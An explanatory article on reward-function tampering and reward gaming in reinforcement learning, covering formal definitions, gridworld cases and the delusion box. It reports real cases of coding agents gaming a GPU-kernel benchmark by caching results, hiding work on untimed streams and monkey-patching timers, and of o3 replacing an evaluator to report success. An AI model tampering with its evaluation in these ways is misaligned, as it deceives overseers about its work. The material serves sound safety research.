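# Reward-function influence: when an agent's optimal policy changes its own reward function

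## What does it mean for a reward function to be something an agent can change?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. Designers choose the rule that produces this number, called the reward function, so that doing the task well earns a high total. Textbook models place the rule outside the environment, where the agent's actions can't change it. In a working system, the rule has to exist somewhere, such as in a program on a nearby computer, a model trained on people's ratings, or the mind of a user who decides whether to click. An agent that can affect the computer, the ratings or the user can therefore affect the rule that determines its reward. Any such effect, wanted or unwanted, is called reward-function influence. Formal work on it is about when a reward-maximising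 agent does best by exerting this influence.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The next state depends only on the present state and action, which is the Markov property that gives the model its name. In chess, a state is a position with the agent to move, an action is a legal move, and the transition rule covers the opponent's reply. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, gives the reward function for chess as 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one, and 0 for all others.

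A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state, it assigns a probability to each available action. The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count. If the horizon is m and Rₜ is the reward at step t, the expected return of a policy is

E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ],

the average total over all the ways that events could unfold while the agent follows the policy. Models with no last step multiply the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, so that the total stays finite. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. With finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is optimal from every starting state at once, so what an optimal policy does is a matter of calculation and needs no guess about an agent's psychology.

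In chess, no move changes how much a win is worth. The reward function is a fixed part of the problem's definition, and the agent can only choose which states to steer towards. Modeling a reward function that actions can change requires one more variable.

### The reward parameter

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, supply it. They write the reward in state S as R(S; Θ), where the reward parameter Θ fixes which reward function is in force. R itself never changes. It is like a form with blanks, and Θ is what fills them in. Now let Θ vary over time. Θₜ is the setting in force at time t, and Θ∗ is the setting the designer meant. The same state then has two rewards:

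observed reward: Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward: R∗ₜ = R(Sₜ; Θ∗)

A standard agent maximises the expected sum of the observed reward, which is the reward it receives. The designer cares about the intended reward. These can differ even if the agent has changed nothing, because Θ may be wrong from the start and stay wrong.

The parameter Θₜ changes from one step to the next according to a probability distribution, P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, Θ∗, Sₜ, Aₜ). The agent can change the parameter because the distribution depends on its action, Aₜ. The distribution also depends on Θ∗, so a user who knows what the reward function should be can change the parameter too. The form of the distribution doesn't distinguish between a programmer's patch and a break-in by the agent.

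Θ stands for different things in different systems. In the simplest case, it is program code. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game, and a capable enough agent could in principle use this bug to rewrite the score.

Engineers often learn a reward function from human feedback because they cannot write a good one by hand. In the common method that Van Roy describes, people see two stretches of behaviour and choose the one they prefer. The probability that they choose stretch h over stretch h′ is modelled as σ(total reward of h − total reward of h′), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal totals give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. A neural network with weights Θ computes the rewards, and training adjusts Θ to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If training continues while the agent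 acts, the agent can change Θ without editing any code, by affecting what people choose or which choices reach the training data.

Θ can also stand for a person's preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), in which the parameter is a person's cognitive state and evolves with the environment under a joint transition rule. They informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning method would produce if run on that person today. Such a method picks up hunger, mood and mistaken beliefs along with settled preferences, and Carroll and colleagues leave open which of these ought to count when they change. Their model also has no Θ∗. A designer who writes code or trains a reward model can at least point to the function they intended, but when a person's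 own judgements change, it is an open question which of them should serve as the standard.

### What a change achieves

"The reward function" can mean quite different things in a system, and the effect of changing it differs accordingly.

A planner predicts where each course of action would lead, adds up the reward along each predicted future and picks the course with the highest expected total. It can also predict changes to the reward function itself. If it scores each future state by the function that will be in force at that time, a future in which Θ has moved to a setting that gives higher rewards scores higher, so the planner has a reason to bring the change about. If it scores every future by the present function, the higher rewards a later function would give don't count, though the change would still alter what it plans for afterwards.

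A learner uses reward as a training signal. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the expected return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. If an altered function gives a reward of 10 where the old one gave 1, the estimate for the rewarded action rises and the system takes that action more often. This happens even if the system changed the function by chance, without representing it or foreseeing that the change would increase its reward, as long as the updates are still running. After training stops, the same change has no effect on the system's parameters.

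Where learning happens therefore matters. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that learns during deployment, so it acts in the same environment that computes its reward. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but leave the details to later work.

People also use a reward function to score a finished system. DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems* keeps this score separate from the agent's reward by using a performance function, hidden from the agent, to measure whether it reached its objective safely. Tampering with such a score changes what people believe about the system, and therefore whether they release, retrain or discard it, but doesn't itself change the agent's plans or parameters. The separation is weaker for self-improving agents, which carry modified parts of their own software from one round to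 the next. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that a corrupted check can therefore persist and compound.

A single program often does all of this at once, so it is easy to switch meanings in the middle of an argument. Theorems about optimal policies apply most directly to planners. Whether a learner ends up behaving the same way depends on what it tries during training and how far what it learns generalises, so that question has to be settled by experiment.

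### Causal influence diagrams

Calculating an optimal policy requires exact probabilities and rewards, which the designers of real systems seldom have. A causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows never form a loop, gives part of the answer from its structure alone. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes for the quantities it maximises, and round chance nodes for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X can affect Y. Dotted arrows into decision nodes, called information links, show what the agent knows when it chooses, which is all its policy can depend on.

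*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a recommender system to examine whether an agent has a reason to influence a user's opinions. The agent selects posts, which affect the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together affect clicks, which are the agent's utility. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, such as the user's opinions, if controlling X is a means to utility. Formally, this holds if, under every optimal policy, expected utility would change if X took the value it would have had under some other decision while the actual decision stayed the same.

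They then prove that a diagram admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In other words, the agent must be able to affect X, and X must be able to affect the utility. For example, the opinions a user held before seeing any posts influence clicks, but no directed path leads to them from the agent's choice, so changing them cannot be an instrumental goal. The opinions the user holds afterwards do lie on such a path, so changing them can be.

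The rule also suggests that designers could remove the incentive to shift opinions by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Posts would still affect opinions, but opinions would no longer affect the utility. This works only if the predictions reflect the user's original preferences, unaffected by earlier posts. Even then, an optimal policy may still change opinions as a side effect. A diagram rules out every effect on a variable only if it has no path from the decision to that variable, a point that *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses in its analysis of intention.

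When a path exists, the theorem guarantees only that the diagram "admits" an incentive, meaning that some choice of probabilities consistent with the diagram produces it. The actual probabilities may not, because an arrow from X to Y allows Y to depend on X but doesn't require it. For example, if a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, an agent may be able to change it but has nothing to gain by doing so. If there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities are. A diagram also can't be used to rank incentives, and a designer who leaves out a causal connection could wrongly conclude that an incentive is absent.

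Suppose a variable can affect an agent's utility only through the agent's own later actions, as with a thermometer that the agent reads before it sets the heating. Everitt and colleagues observe that the agent then has only one possible reason to influence the variable, which is to make it more informative about something else. The agent would benefit from making the thermometer more accurate, but not from fixing its reading at a comfortable temperature.

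In the ordinary MDP diagram, the action A₁ leads to the state S₂, which leads to the reward R₂. Suppose we add a fixed Θ that the agent doesn't know, with arrows from it into every reward. By the path rule, the agent still has no incentive to influence Θ, because no arrow runs from any action to it. Once Θ can change over time, the diagram gains an arrow from A₁ to Θ₂, and the agent can influence its reward along A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ as well as along A₁ → S₂ → R₂. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter say that designers want the agent to use the path through the state, not the one through Θ.

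### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

To find out whether the second route pays, one needs numbers, and Everitt and colleagues supply them in a model small enough to work out by hand. The agent moves around a grid that holds one diamond, two rocks, a wall and a goal area. It pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it from a neighbouring cell. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area and rocks kept out. At each time step the observed reward is

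Rₜ = Θₜ(diamond) × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θₜ(rock) × (rocks in the goal area).

Each of the two parameters is either +1 or −1, and each has its own tile on the grid. When the agent stands on one of these tiles, the corresponding parameter flips. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can walk over the user tile and the parameter tiles, but it cannot cross or push the wall.

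The function starts out wrong: it pays for rocks and penalises diamonds. The formula gives the following observed reward per time step.

| Parameter setting | Diamond in goal area | Both rocks in goal area | Diamond and both rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: diamond −1, rock +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Intended: diamond +1, rock −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Both +1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Both −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

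The intended reward always follows the row for the intended setting, whichever setting is in force.

Other versions of the gridworld begin with a correct reward function. In the one that Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe, words on the board set the reward and the agent can push them around, an idea they took from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use a single switch that changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while diamonds still score higher on the measure of true performance. Leaving the function alone is always safe when it starts out correct, but when the initial setting is wrong, an agent that never touches Θ leaves the error in place. The agent can correct the error by visiting the user, or by stepping once on each parameter tile, which flips both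 values and produces the same setting without involving the user.

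## How do formal models define influence on the reward?

The rule for how the reward parameter evolves, P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, Θ∗, Sₜ, Aₜ), doesn't distinguish a correction by the user from a change the agent makes for itself. Researchers have therefore added to this rule in three ways to define when an agent influences its reward function, or has a reason to. The resulting definitions disagree about some very simple cases.

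### Breaking the designer's conditions

Everitt and colleagues define tampering in terms of the designer's expectations. A designer may know that the reward function is wrong today but still expect it to become right as long as certain conditions hold, typically that the agent doesn't change the function's code or interfere with the feedback that trains it. The model represents these conditions as a set C of state-action pairs. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences Θ by causing some of the conditions to fail.

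A change in Θ therefore does not always count as tampering. Suppose a device receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. Both kinds of update change Θ, but only the device's own update violates the condition that updates come from the manufacturer.

In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the conditions are that the agent doesn't step on the parameter tiles and doesn't walk around the user. The first is easy to write as a set of state-action pairs, because C can leave out every move onto a parameter tile. Walking around the user is a route made up of several moves, so C can exclude it only if the state records whether the agent has visited the user, or if the designer can identify particular moves that lead past the user's tile.

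An agent that walks round the user also leaves Θ unchanged. Everitt and colleagues still count this as tampering, because preventing an update is one way to influence the function. They implicitly compare Θ with what it would have become if the agent had kept to the conditions.

### Having a use for the change

The instrumental control incentive depends on what the agent gains. For the reward parameter, the condition that Everitt and colleagues set in *Agent Incentives* is that, for every optimal policy,

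E[U(Θ_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Here U is the agent's total utility, o is what it observes when it decides, and Θ_d is the parameter's value under some other decision d. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* with two copies of the decision. The first affects the world only through the variable in question, and the second affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects utility, the agent has the incentive.

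For example, suppose the agent has set both parameters to +1 and pushed the diamond and both rocks into the goal area, which gives an observed reward of +3 per time step. If the objects stay where they are but Θ takes the value it would have had if the agent had stood still (−1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks), the reward falls to +1. The agent's control of Θ adds 2 per step, so this policy passes the test.

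Under an earlier concept, the intervention incentive, an agent has an incentive on any variable it would gain from setting at will, even if it can't affect that variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would then always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. By the same standard, an agent in an ordinary MDP would usually have an incentive on its reward function, although none of its actions can affect that function.

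### Departing from what would have happened anyway

Carroll and colleagues compare the agent with one that does nothing. They write the path of the reward parameter over H steps as ξ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}), and assume an inaction policy, π_noop, that always takes a do-nothing action. The distribution P(ξ | π_noop) is the natural reward evolution. It allows for a person whose preferences would have drifted by themselves. Two definitions follow:

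- A policy π influences the reward if P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop).
- An objective creates an incentive for influence if P(ξ | π∗) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop) for every policy π∗ that is optimal for that objective.

Influence here depends on the path the reward parameter takes, including when it changes, not on how much reward the agent receives. If the user would have corrected the reward function at step 5 anyway, an agent that brings the correction forward to step 2 has influenced the reward, even though the function ends up the same.

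The definition doesn't depend on the agent's reasons for acting. For example, if an objective rewards a policy only for being random, the optimal policy picks actions uniformly, regardless of anyone's preferences. If those actions happen to change the person's reward function, the objective creates an incentive for influence under this definition, though "incentive" is a slightly odd word for it.

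Carroll and colleagues chose this breadth deliberately. Earlier work often tried to ensure that agents had no use for influence, assuming that influence as a side effect would do less harm. Carroll and colleagues cite a simulated recommender system from Farquhar and colleagues as evidence that this assumption often fails.

### Four cases

Small changes to the gridworld give four cases for testing the definitions. In each, the reward function starts out wrong, with −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, and the agent maximises observed reward over a run long enough that the first few steps hardly matter.

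The correction case has no rocks or parameter tiles. The agent visits the user, which raises the diamond parameter to +1, and then delivers the diamond for +1 per step. Without the visit, it could earn at most 0.

The flip case uses the full grid. The agent sets both values to +1 with the parameter tiles and delivers all three objects for a reward of +3 per step.

The avoidance case has the user and all the objects but no parameter tiles. The agent walks around the user and delivers both rocks for +2 per step. After a correction, it could earn only +1, from the diamond.

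In the accident case, walls enclose the diamond and there is no user. The only parameter tile, which is for diamonds, lies in the single passage to the rocks. The agent flips this parameter on its way to the rocks, then delivers both for +2 per step. The flip doesn't affect its reward because no diamond can reach the goal area.

| Case | Tampering, by the intended conditions | Instrumental control incentive on the parameter | Incentive for influence, relative to inaction |
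|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: visits the user | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flip: sets both parameters to +1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoidance: walks round the user | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accident: crosses a tile on the way to the rocks | Yes | No | Yes |

All three definitions agree only on the flip.

They disagree about the correction because only the list of intended conditions records that the designer wanted it. The agent benefits from the visit, since a delivered diamond would otherwise lower its reward by 1 per step. The visit also changes Θ compared with standing still. An instrumental control incentive on Θ means that the agent's control over Θ matters to its utility, whether the agent would prefer the function corrected, corrupted or left alone.

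Avoiding the user doesn't count as influence relative to inaction because the user in this gridworld waits to be visited. The reward function keeps its initial setting whether the agent stands still or walks around the user. If the user walked over and corrected the function at step 5, the correction would happen if the agent did nothing, so an agent that dodged the user would be influencing the reward. The instrumental control incentive doesn't depend on whether the user waits. It allows a comparison with any other decision, including a visit to the user, after which the same two rocks would yield −2 per step instead of +2.

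In the accident case, the agent's reward is +2 whatever value the diamond parameter takes, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that parameter. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects, even when every optimal policy has them. The agent has still tampered, because it broke the rule about parameter tiles and changed Θ. Because every optimal policy goes through the passage, the objective also creates an incentive for influence relative to inaction.

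An agent can also change its reward function by accident out of ignorance, for example if flipping the parameter would raise its reward but it doesn't know what the tile does. *Agent Incentives* doesn't treat this case separately, but *The Reasons that Agents Act* does. In the simplest form of its definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that another action would also cause that outcome would make the other action just as good for the agent. If both parameters were guaranteed to be +1 anyway, the agent in the flip case could skip the tiles, so it intended the change. If the diamond parameter were guaranteed to flip, the agent in the accident case would still need to use the passage, so it didn't intend the flip.

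The causal diagram behind this test can describe either the world or the agent's beliefs about it. The paper borrows a case from philosophy in which Louis, driving nervously to kill his uncle, runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted but didn't intend to cause it that way, because he thought the pedestrian was someone else. Similarly, if an agent doesn't know what the tile does, the diagram of its beliefs has no arrow from its decision to Θ, so it doesn't intend to change Θ. A diagram of the actual gridworld does have that arrow, and may therefore contain an incentive that the agent isn't aware of. The comparison with inaction gives the same result with either diagram.

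### What the definitions take from outside the mathematics

The modeler must first decide which part of the world is the reward function. The gridworld can also be described without Θ. In that description, the parameter tiles are switches whose positions are part of the state, and the reward is a fixed function of the objects and the switches. This is an ordinary MDP with the same transitions, rewards and optimal policies, but nobody can change its reward function. Everitt and colleagues therefore accept that nobody can tell from a standard MDP alone whether an agent has tampered with its reward function.

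The line between θ and the external state is harder to draw in people. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants an assistant to serve breakfast. By serving the meal, the assistant changed the person's reward function if hunger is part of θ, but only the external state if hunger belongs there. Carroll and colleagues lean towards leaving hunger and beliefs out of the reward function, though their model works with either choice.

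For tampering, the designer must also supply the intended conditions. If the designer lists the parameter tiles but forgets the user, the agent in the avoidance case violates no listed condition, so its behavior doesn't count as tampering. To write a complete list, the designer would have to foresee every way the agent might reach the function or the people who update it.

To identify an instrumental control incentive, the analyst needs the causal structure and has to fit it into a framework built for a single decision. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to do this for an agent that acts many times. The analyst can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, as in the four cases above, but this works only when there is a single agent and doesn't show which of the agent's steps the incentive applies to. The analyst can also examine one decision while holding all the others fixed,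 which is unrealistic if those decisions would change in response. For instance, a user who notices the agent heading for the parameter tiles would probably change their behavior.

### When there is no way to do nothing

The comparison with inaction needs a do-nothing policy, and many systems don't have an obvious one. Carroll and colleagues use inaction to estimate how a person's reward function would have evolved without the system, but an inactive system can differ from an absent one. For example, a therapy chatbot that never replies is not the same as no chatbot, because the person may be waiting for an answer.

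A recommender system has no obvious do-nothing action, because it always has to recommend something. In one of their examples, it chooses between ordinary news and clickbait, which leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. They treat showing news as the do-nothing action because they expect a recommender that follows users' votes to show news by default, though they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The choice determines which policy counts as influence. Always showing clickbait influences the user if the baseline is news, but if the baseline is clickbait, always showing news does, because it prevents the disillusionment that clickbait would have caused.

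One can avoid the baseline by checking whether any two policies lead to different distributions over ξ. If no two policies do, Carroll and colleagues call the reward uninfluenceable. Researchers studying learned reward functions similarly check whether the expected result of learning depends on the agent's policy. Comparing distributions over ξ describes the setting as a whole, but when two policies lead to different distributions, it doesn't show which one influences the reward.

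Another option is to compare the agent with several alternatives. The full definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* uses a reference set of policies that the agent could have followed instead. A similar set for a recommender might include a chronological feed, a ranking by votes and a random selection. If the user's preferences develop differently under the recommender than under any of these, the case for calling it influence is fairly strong. If they differ from only one, the answer still depends on which alternative seems most natural. Carroll and colleagues conclude from this difficulty that designers should be especially careful about influence when they can't say what inaction would be.

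### Good and bad influence

Under the gridworld's conditions, an agent that corrects the reward function by stepping once on each parameter tile has tampered, even though visiting the user would have produced the same setting. There is good reason for this rule, since a designer usually can't check whether a function the agent chose for itself is the right one. But the rule depends on the designer's judgement, when writing the list, about who may change the function. A designer who cared only about the resulting function could write a list that permits the same steps.

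The other two definitions don't include any such judgement, so the user's correction and the flip get the same answers in the table. Carroll and colleagues use a pair of examples to argue that no general rule based on the rewards themselves, such as counting influence as good if the person approves of it afterwards, can make this judgement adequately.

In the first example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates doing nothing at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. After seeing them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates doing nothing at −100 and being shown more at 100. If the system stops, he returns to his original view. In the second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge makes her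 energetic, and she then rates being left alone at −100 and nudges at 100.

The two models have the same states, actions, transitions and rewards, and differ only in the names. Many people would object to what happens to Bob and approve of what happens to Diana. A rule that uses only the model's structure treats both cases the same way, so it must conflict with one of these judgements. For example, a rule that accepts approval afterwards would justify both cases, while a rule that requires approval beforehand would justify neither.

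One could object that the models leave out what makes the cases different, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues grant that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but doubt that designers could identify everything relevant and get people to express it as rewards. It also isn't obvious that the trainer's influence on Diana is good. She didn't want to be nudged at the time, and they point out that ignoring this may be paternalistic.

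## How does changing the reward function differ from exploiting a flawed one?

In reward gaming, an agent collects reward that its designer never meant to give, without influencing the reward parameter Θ. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the faulty reward function initially rewards rocks, so an agent that pushes both rocks into the goal area without changing Θ gets +2 per time step, while the intended reward is −2.

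Comparing gaming with tampering takes one more variable. The reward functions in the gridworld so far read the state directly, but a real one works from a camera image, a log file or a sensor reading. Everitt and colleagues write this input as Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ), where Θᴼ fixes how the features that matter to the task show up in what the function receives. In the simplest case, the observed reward is then

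Rₜ = R(O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ); Θₜ).

An agent can raise this number through S, Θ or Θᴼ. If it only steers towards states that the function rewards too highly, it is gaming. If it changes Θ in a way that violates the designer's conditions, it is tampering with the reward function. If it changes Θᴼ so that the function receives false information, it is tampering with the input. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

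Everitt and colleagues count a change in Θᴼ as tampering only if it takes Θᴼ outside its intended range. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but designers expect that, so it isn't tampering. Everitt and colleagues also define Θᴼ by the features that matter to the task, because a camera with a photograph taped in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it, even though the photograph breaks the link between the image and the diamonds.

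### Making a kernel look fast

Coding agents have done all of this on a single kind of task, writing GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out computations on graphics chips. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA with 235 such problems. The agent receives a correct reference program and has to write a faster one with the same outputs. The benchmark checks the outputs and times the code over many runs. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores

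1 / (1 + (T − T_min) / (T_base − T_min)),

where T is the measured runtime, T_min is a calculated lower limit for the hardware, and T_base is the runtime of a good existing solution. Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the existing solution takes 100. A kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, and one that takes 50 scores 1. A reading below the limit prompts an inspection, since no honest kernel should beat it.

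An agent can raise its kernel's score without speeding up the computation. Some agents computed the result once, during the correctness check, then stored it and copied it during the timed runs. The timer measured those runs correctly, and the scoring code was intact. The agents were gaming the benchmark, which rewarded fast runs on the assumption that each run would do the computation.

Other agents hid the work from the timer. A GPU processes work in queues called streams, and the timer tracked only one. An agent could launch the computation on another stream so that the timer stopped before the computation finished. This is input tampering because the scoring formula then received a value of T that no longer matched the real runtime.

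Still others replaced the timing functions. A Python program can overwrite functions belonging to other code in the same process, which is called monkey-patching. Replacing the timer this way is reward-function tampering if the timing code is part of the reward function. If the reward function is only the formula above, the patched timer corrupts its input instead. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a clearer case of tampering. METR gave OpenAI's o3 a task based on programming contests, and o3 replaced the evaluator with one that reported success for every submission.

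| Failure | What the agent alters | In the kernel task | NVIDIA's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gaming | Only the states it reaches | Copies a stored result during timed runs | Copies the inputs afresh and shifts their memory addresses, so that the agent can't use an address to look up a stored result |
| Input tampering | The link between real and measured runtime | Runs the work on an untimed stream | Bans extra streams and waits for hidden work to finish |
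| Reward-function tampering | The scoring code | Replaces the timing functions | Checks whether the timing functions still have the same memory addresses |

Lin and colleagues group the exploits by technique and call all of them reward hacking. Their checks flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions.

Unlike that benchmark, which didn't use its score as a training signal, *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning with the measured speedup as its reward. In an early version, 82 of the 250 kernels that the model wrote ran work on extra streams, which produced a false 18-fold speedup. The model also stored results and shrank task parameters, such as the batch size, to reduce the computation. Li and colleagues found that prompting alone couldn't fix the timing exploit, so they changed the measurement to stop the clock only after every stream had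 finished.

### Hackable pairs of reward functions

The best-known formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected return of policy π under two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

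J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change of policy improves performance under one reward function and worsens it under the other. Usually one function is the proxy that the agent optimises and the other is the true reward, though the definition does not depend on which is which.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the two reward functions are a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone (1) above cleaning the other two rooms (0), while the owner ranks them the other way round (1 against 2). If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal, because the kitchen is never worth enough to the owner to overturn the proxy's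 ranking.

That holds only if the robot never chooses at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. This policy scores 0.5 on the proxy reward and 1.5 on the owner's. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the owner's, so the pair is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions R₁ and R₂ is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof is short when policies can remember a coin toss. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither function gives every policy the same value. Then the two functions share a best policy and a worst one, and a mixture can follow the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any policy π is as good as the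 mixture with λ = α under R₁, for some α, and as good as the mixture with λ = β under R₂, for some β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than π under one function and worse under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α must equal β for every policy, and the two rankings are the same. Policies without memory need a separate proof.

Unhackability is a strict test because a pair of reward functions counts as hackable if any change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even though training may never find that change. With a finite set of policies, nontrivial unhackable pairs always exist.

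The definition of hackability compares two reward functions that stay fixed whatever the policy does, so it doesn't cover an agent that replaces one of them. In the gridworld, let R₁ be the initial reward function and R₂ the intended one. This pair is hackable, since delivering a rock raises the return under R₁ and lowers it under R₂. But an agent that sets both parameters to +1 and delivers all three objects gets +3 per step, a reward that neither R₁ nor R₂ gives. Under R₁, the same objects earn +1, and delivering the rocks alone earns +2. Hackability between R₁ and R₂ therefore explains why an agent might collect rocks, but not why it would step on the parameter tiles.

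The difference is larger when the reward function starts out correct. R₁ and R₂ are then the same function, so the pair is trivially unhackable. But in the gridworld of Opryshko and colleagues, an agent can still get more reward by pressing the switch that makes rocks give reward.

### Is tampering just gaming in a larger world?

Skalse and colleagues have an answer to this. They regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking and the line between tampering and gaming as "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle prohibit tampering if the state records its effects. In the gridworld, this means treating the parameter tiles as ordinary switches. Let a state be the pair (s, θ) and define

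R⁺(s, θ) = R(s; θ) and R⁺∗(s, θ) = R(s; Θ∗).

R⁺ and R⁺∗ are now both fixed. Flipping the parameters and delivering everything scores higher than visiting the user and delivering the diamond under R⁺ (+3 per step against +1), but lower under R⁺∗ (−1 against +1). Because the two functions order these policies differently, the pair is hackable, and what looked like tampering is now the gaming of one larger, fixed reward function. Adding Θᴼ to the state lets input tampering be treated the same way.

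The mathematics is correct, and the label does depend on which part of the world one interprets as the reward function, but the larger description leaves out a practical difference. R⁺ assigns a reward for every value of θ, and the designer controls only the part for the value they install. The reward at another value θ′ depends on what the program would output with θ′ in place. The designer can keep improving the installed function, and can add a heavy penalty for touching the parameter tiles, but an agent that overwrites the function also removes the penalty. A penalty incurred before the change takes effect could still deter the agent, but only if it outweighs all the reward the new function would give afterwards, and the agent may be able to choose that amount.

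So the two problems call for different remedies, even where they are mathematically the same. Africa and Ting (2026) argue in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specification, while manipulation of the measurement calls for a system in which the agent has no control over its reward signal. NVIDIA's defences support this distinction, because copying the inputs afresh does nothing about a replaced timer, and checking the timer's address doesn't reveal a stored result. The remedies overlap somewhat, since the benchmark also has a language model read every submission for suspicious code, which can catch exploits of any kind. Reward-function tampering can also be addressed by changing how the agent uses its reward function, for example by having it judge all futures by its current reward function.

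### The delusion box

The classic model of input tampering predates this terminology. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. The world produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). The agent writes the function d as part of its action. At the start, d leaves observations unchanged.

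Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use the box. The reward of their reinforcement-learning agent arrives as part of its observation and lies between 0 and 1, so the agent can program the box to report 1 forever. It does so once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without the box would always pay the maximum. The first quantity is larger when

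P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box by the time P passes about 0.67. If it earns 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91. Exploration can raise P as close to 1 as necessary.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations also uses the box, to show itself the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses it to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results, and give full proofs only where they could. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, adds that seeking knowledge is too specialised an aim to solve the problem for agents built for other purposes.

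Some of these agents lose information by using the box. The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify the reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, but an agent whose goal depends on everything it sees has to falsify the whole observation, which blinds it. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about real designs. If the agent and its reward function share a camera, covering the lens deprives the agent of information it needs. If they have separate cameras, the agent can cover the reward function's camera and still see through its own, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper.

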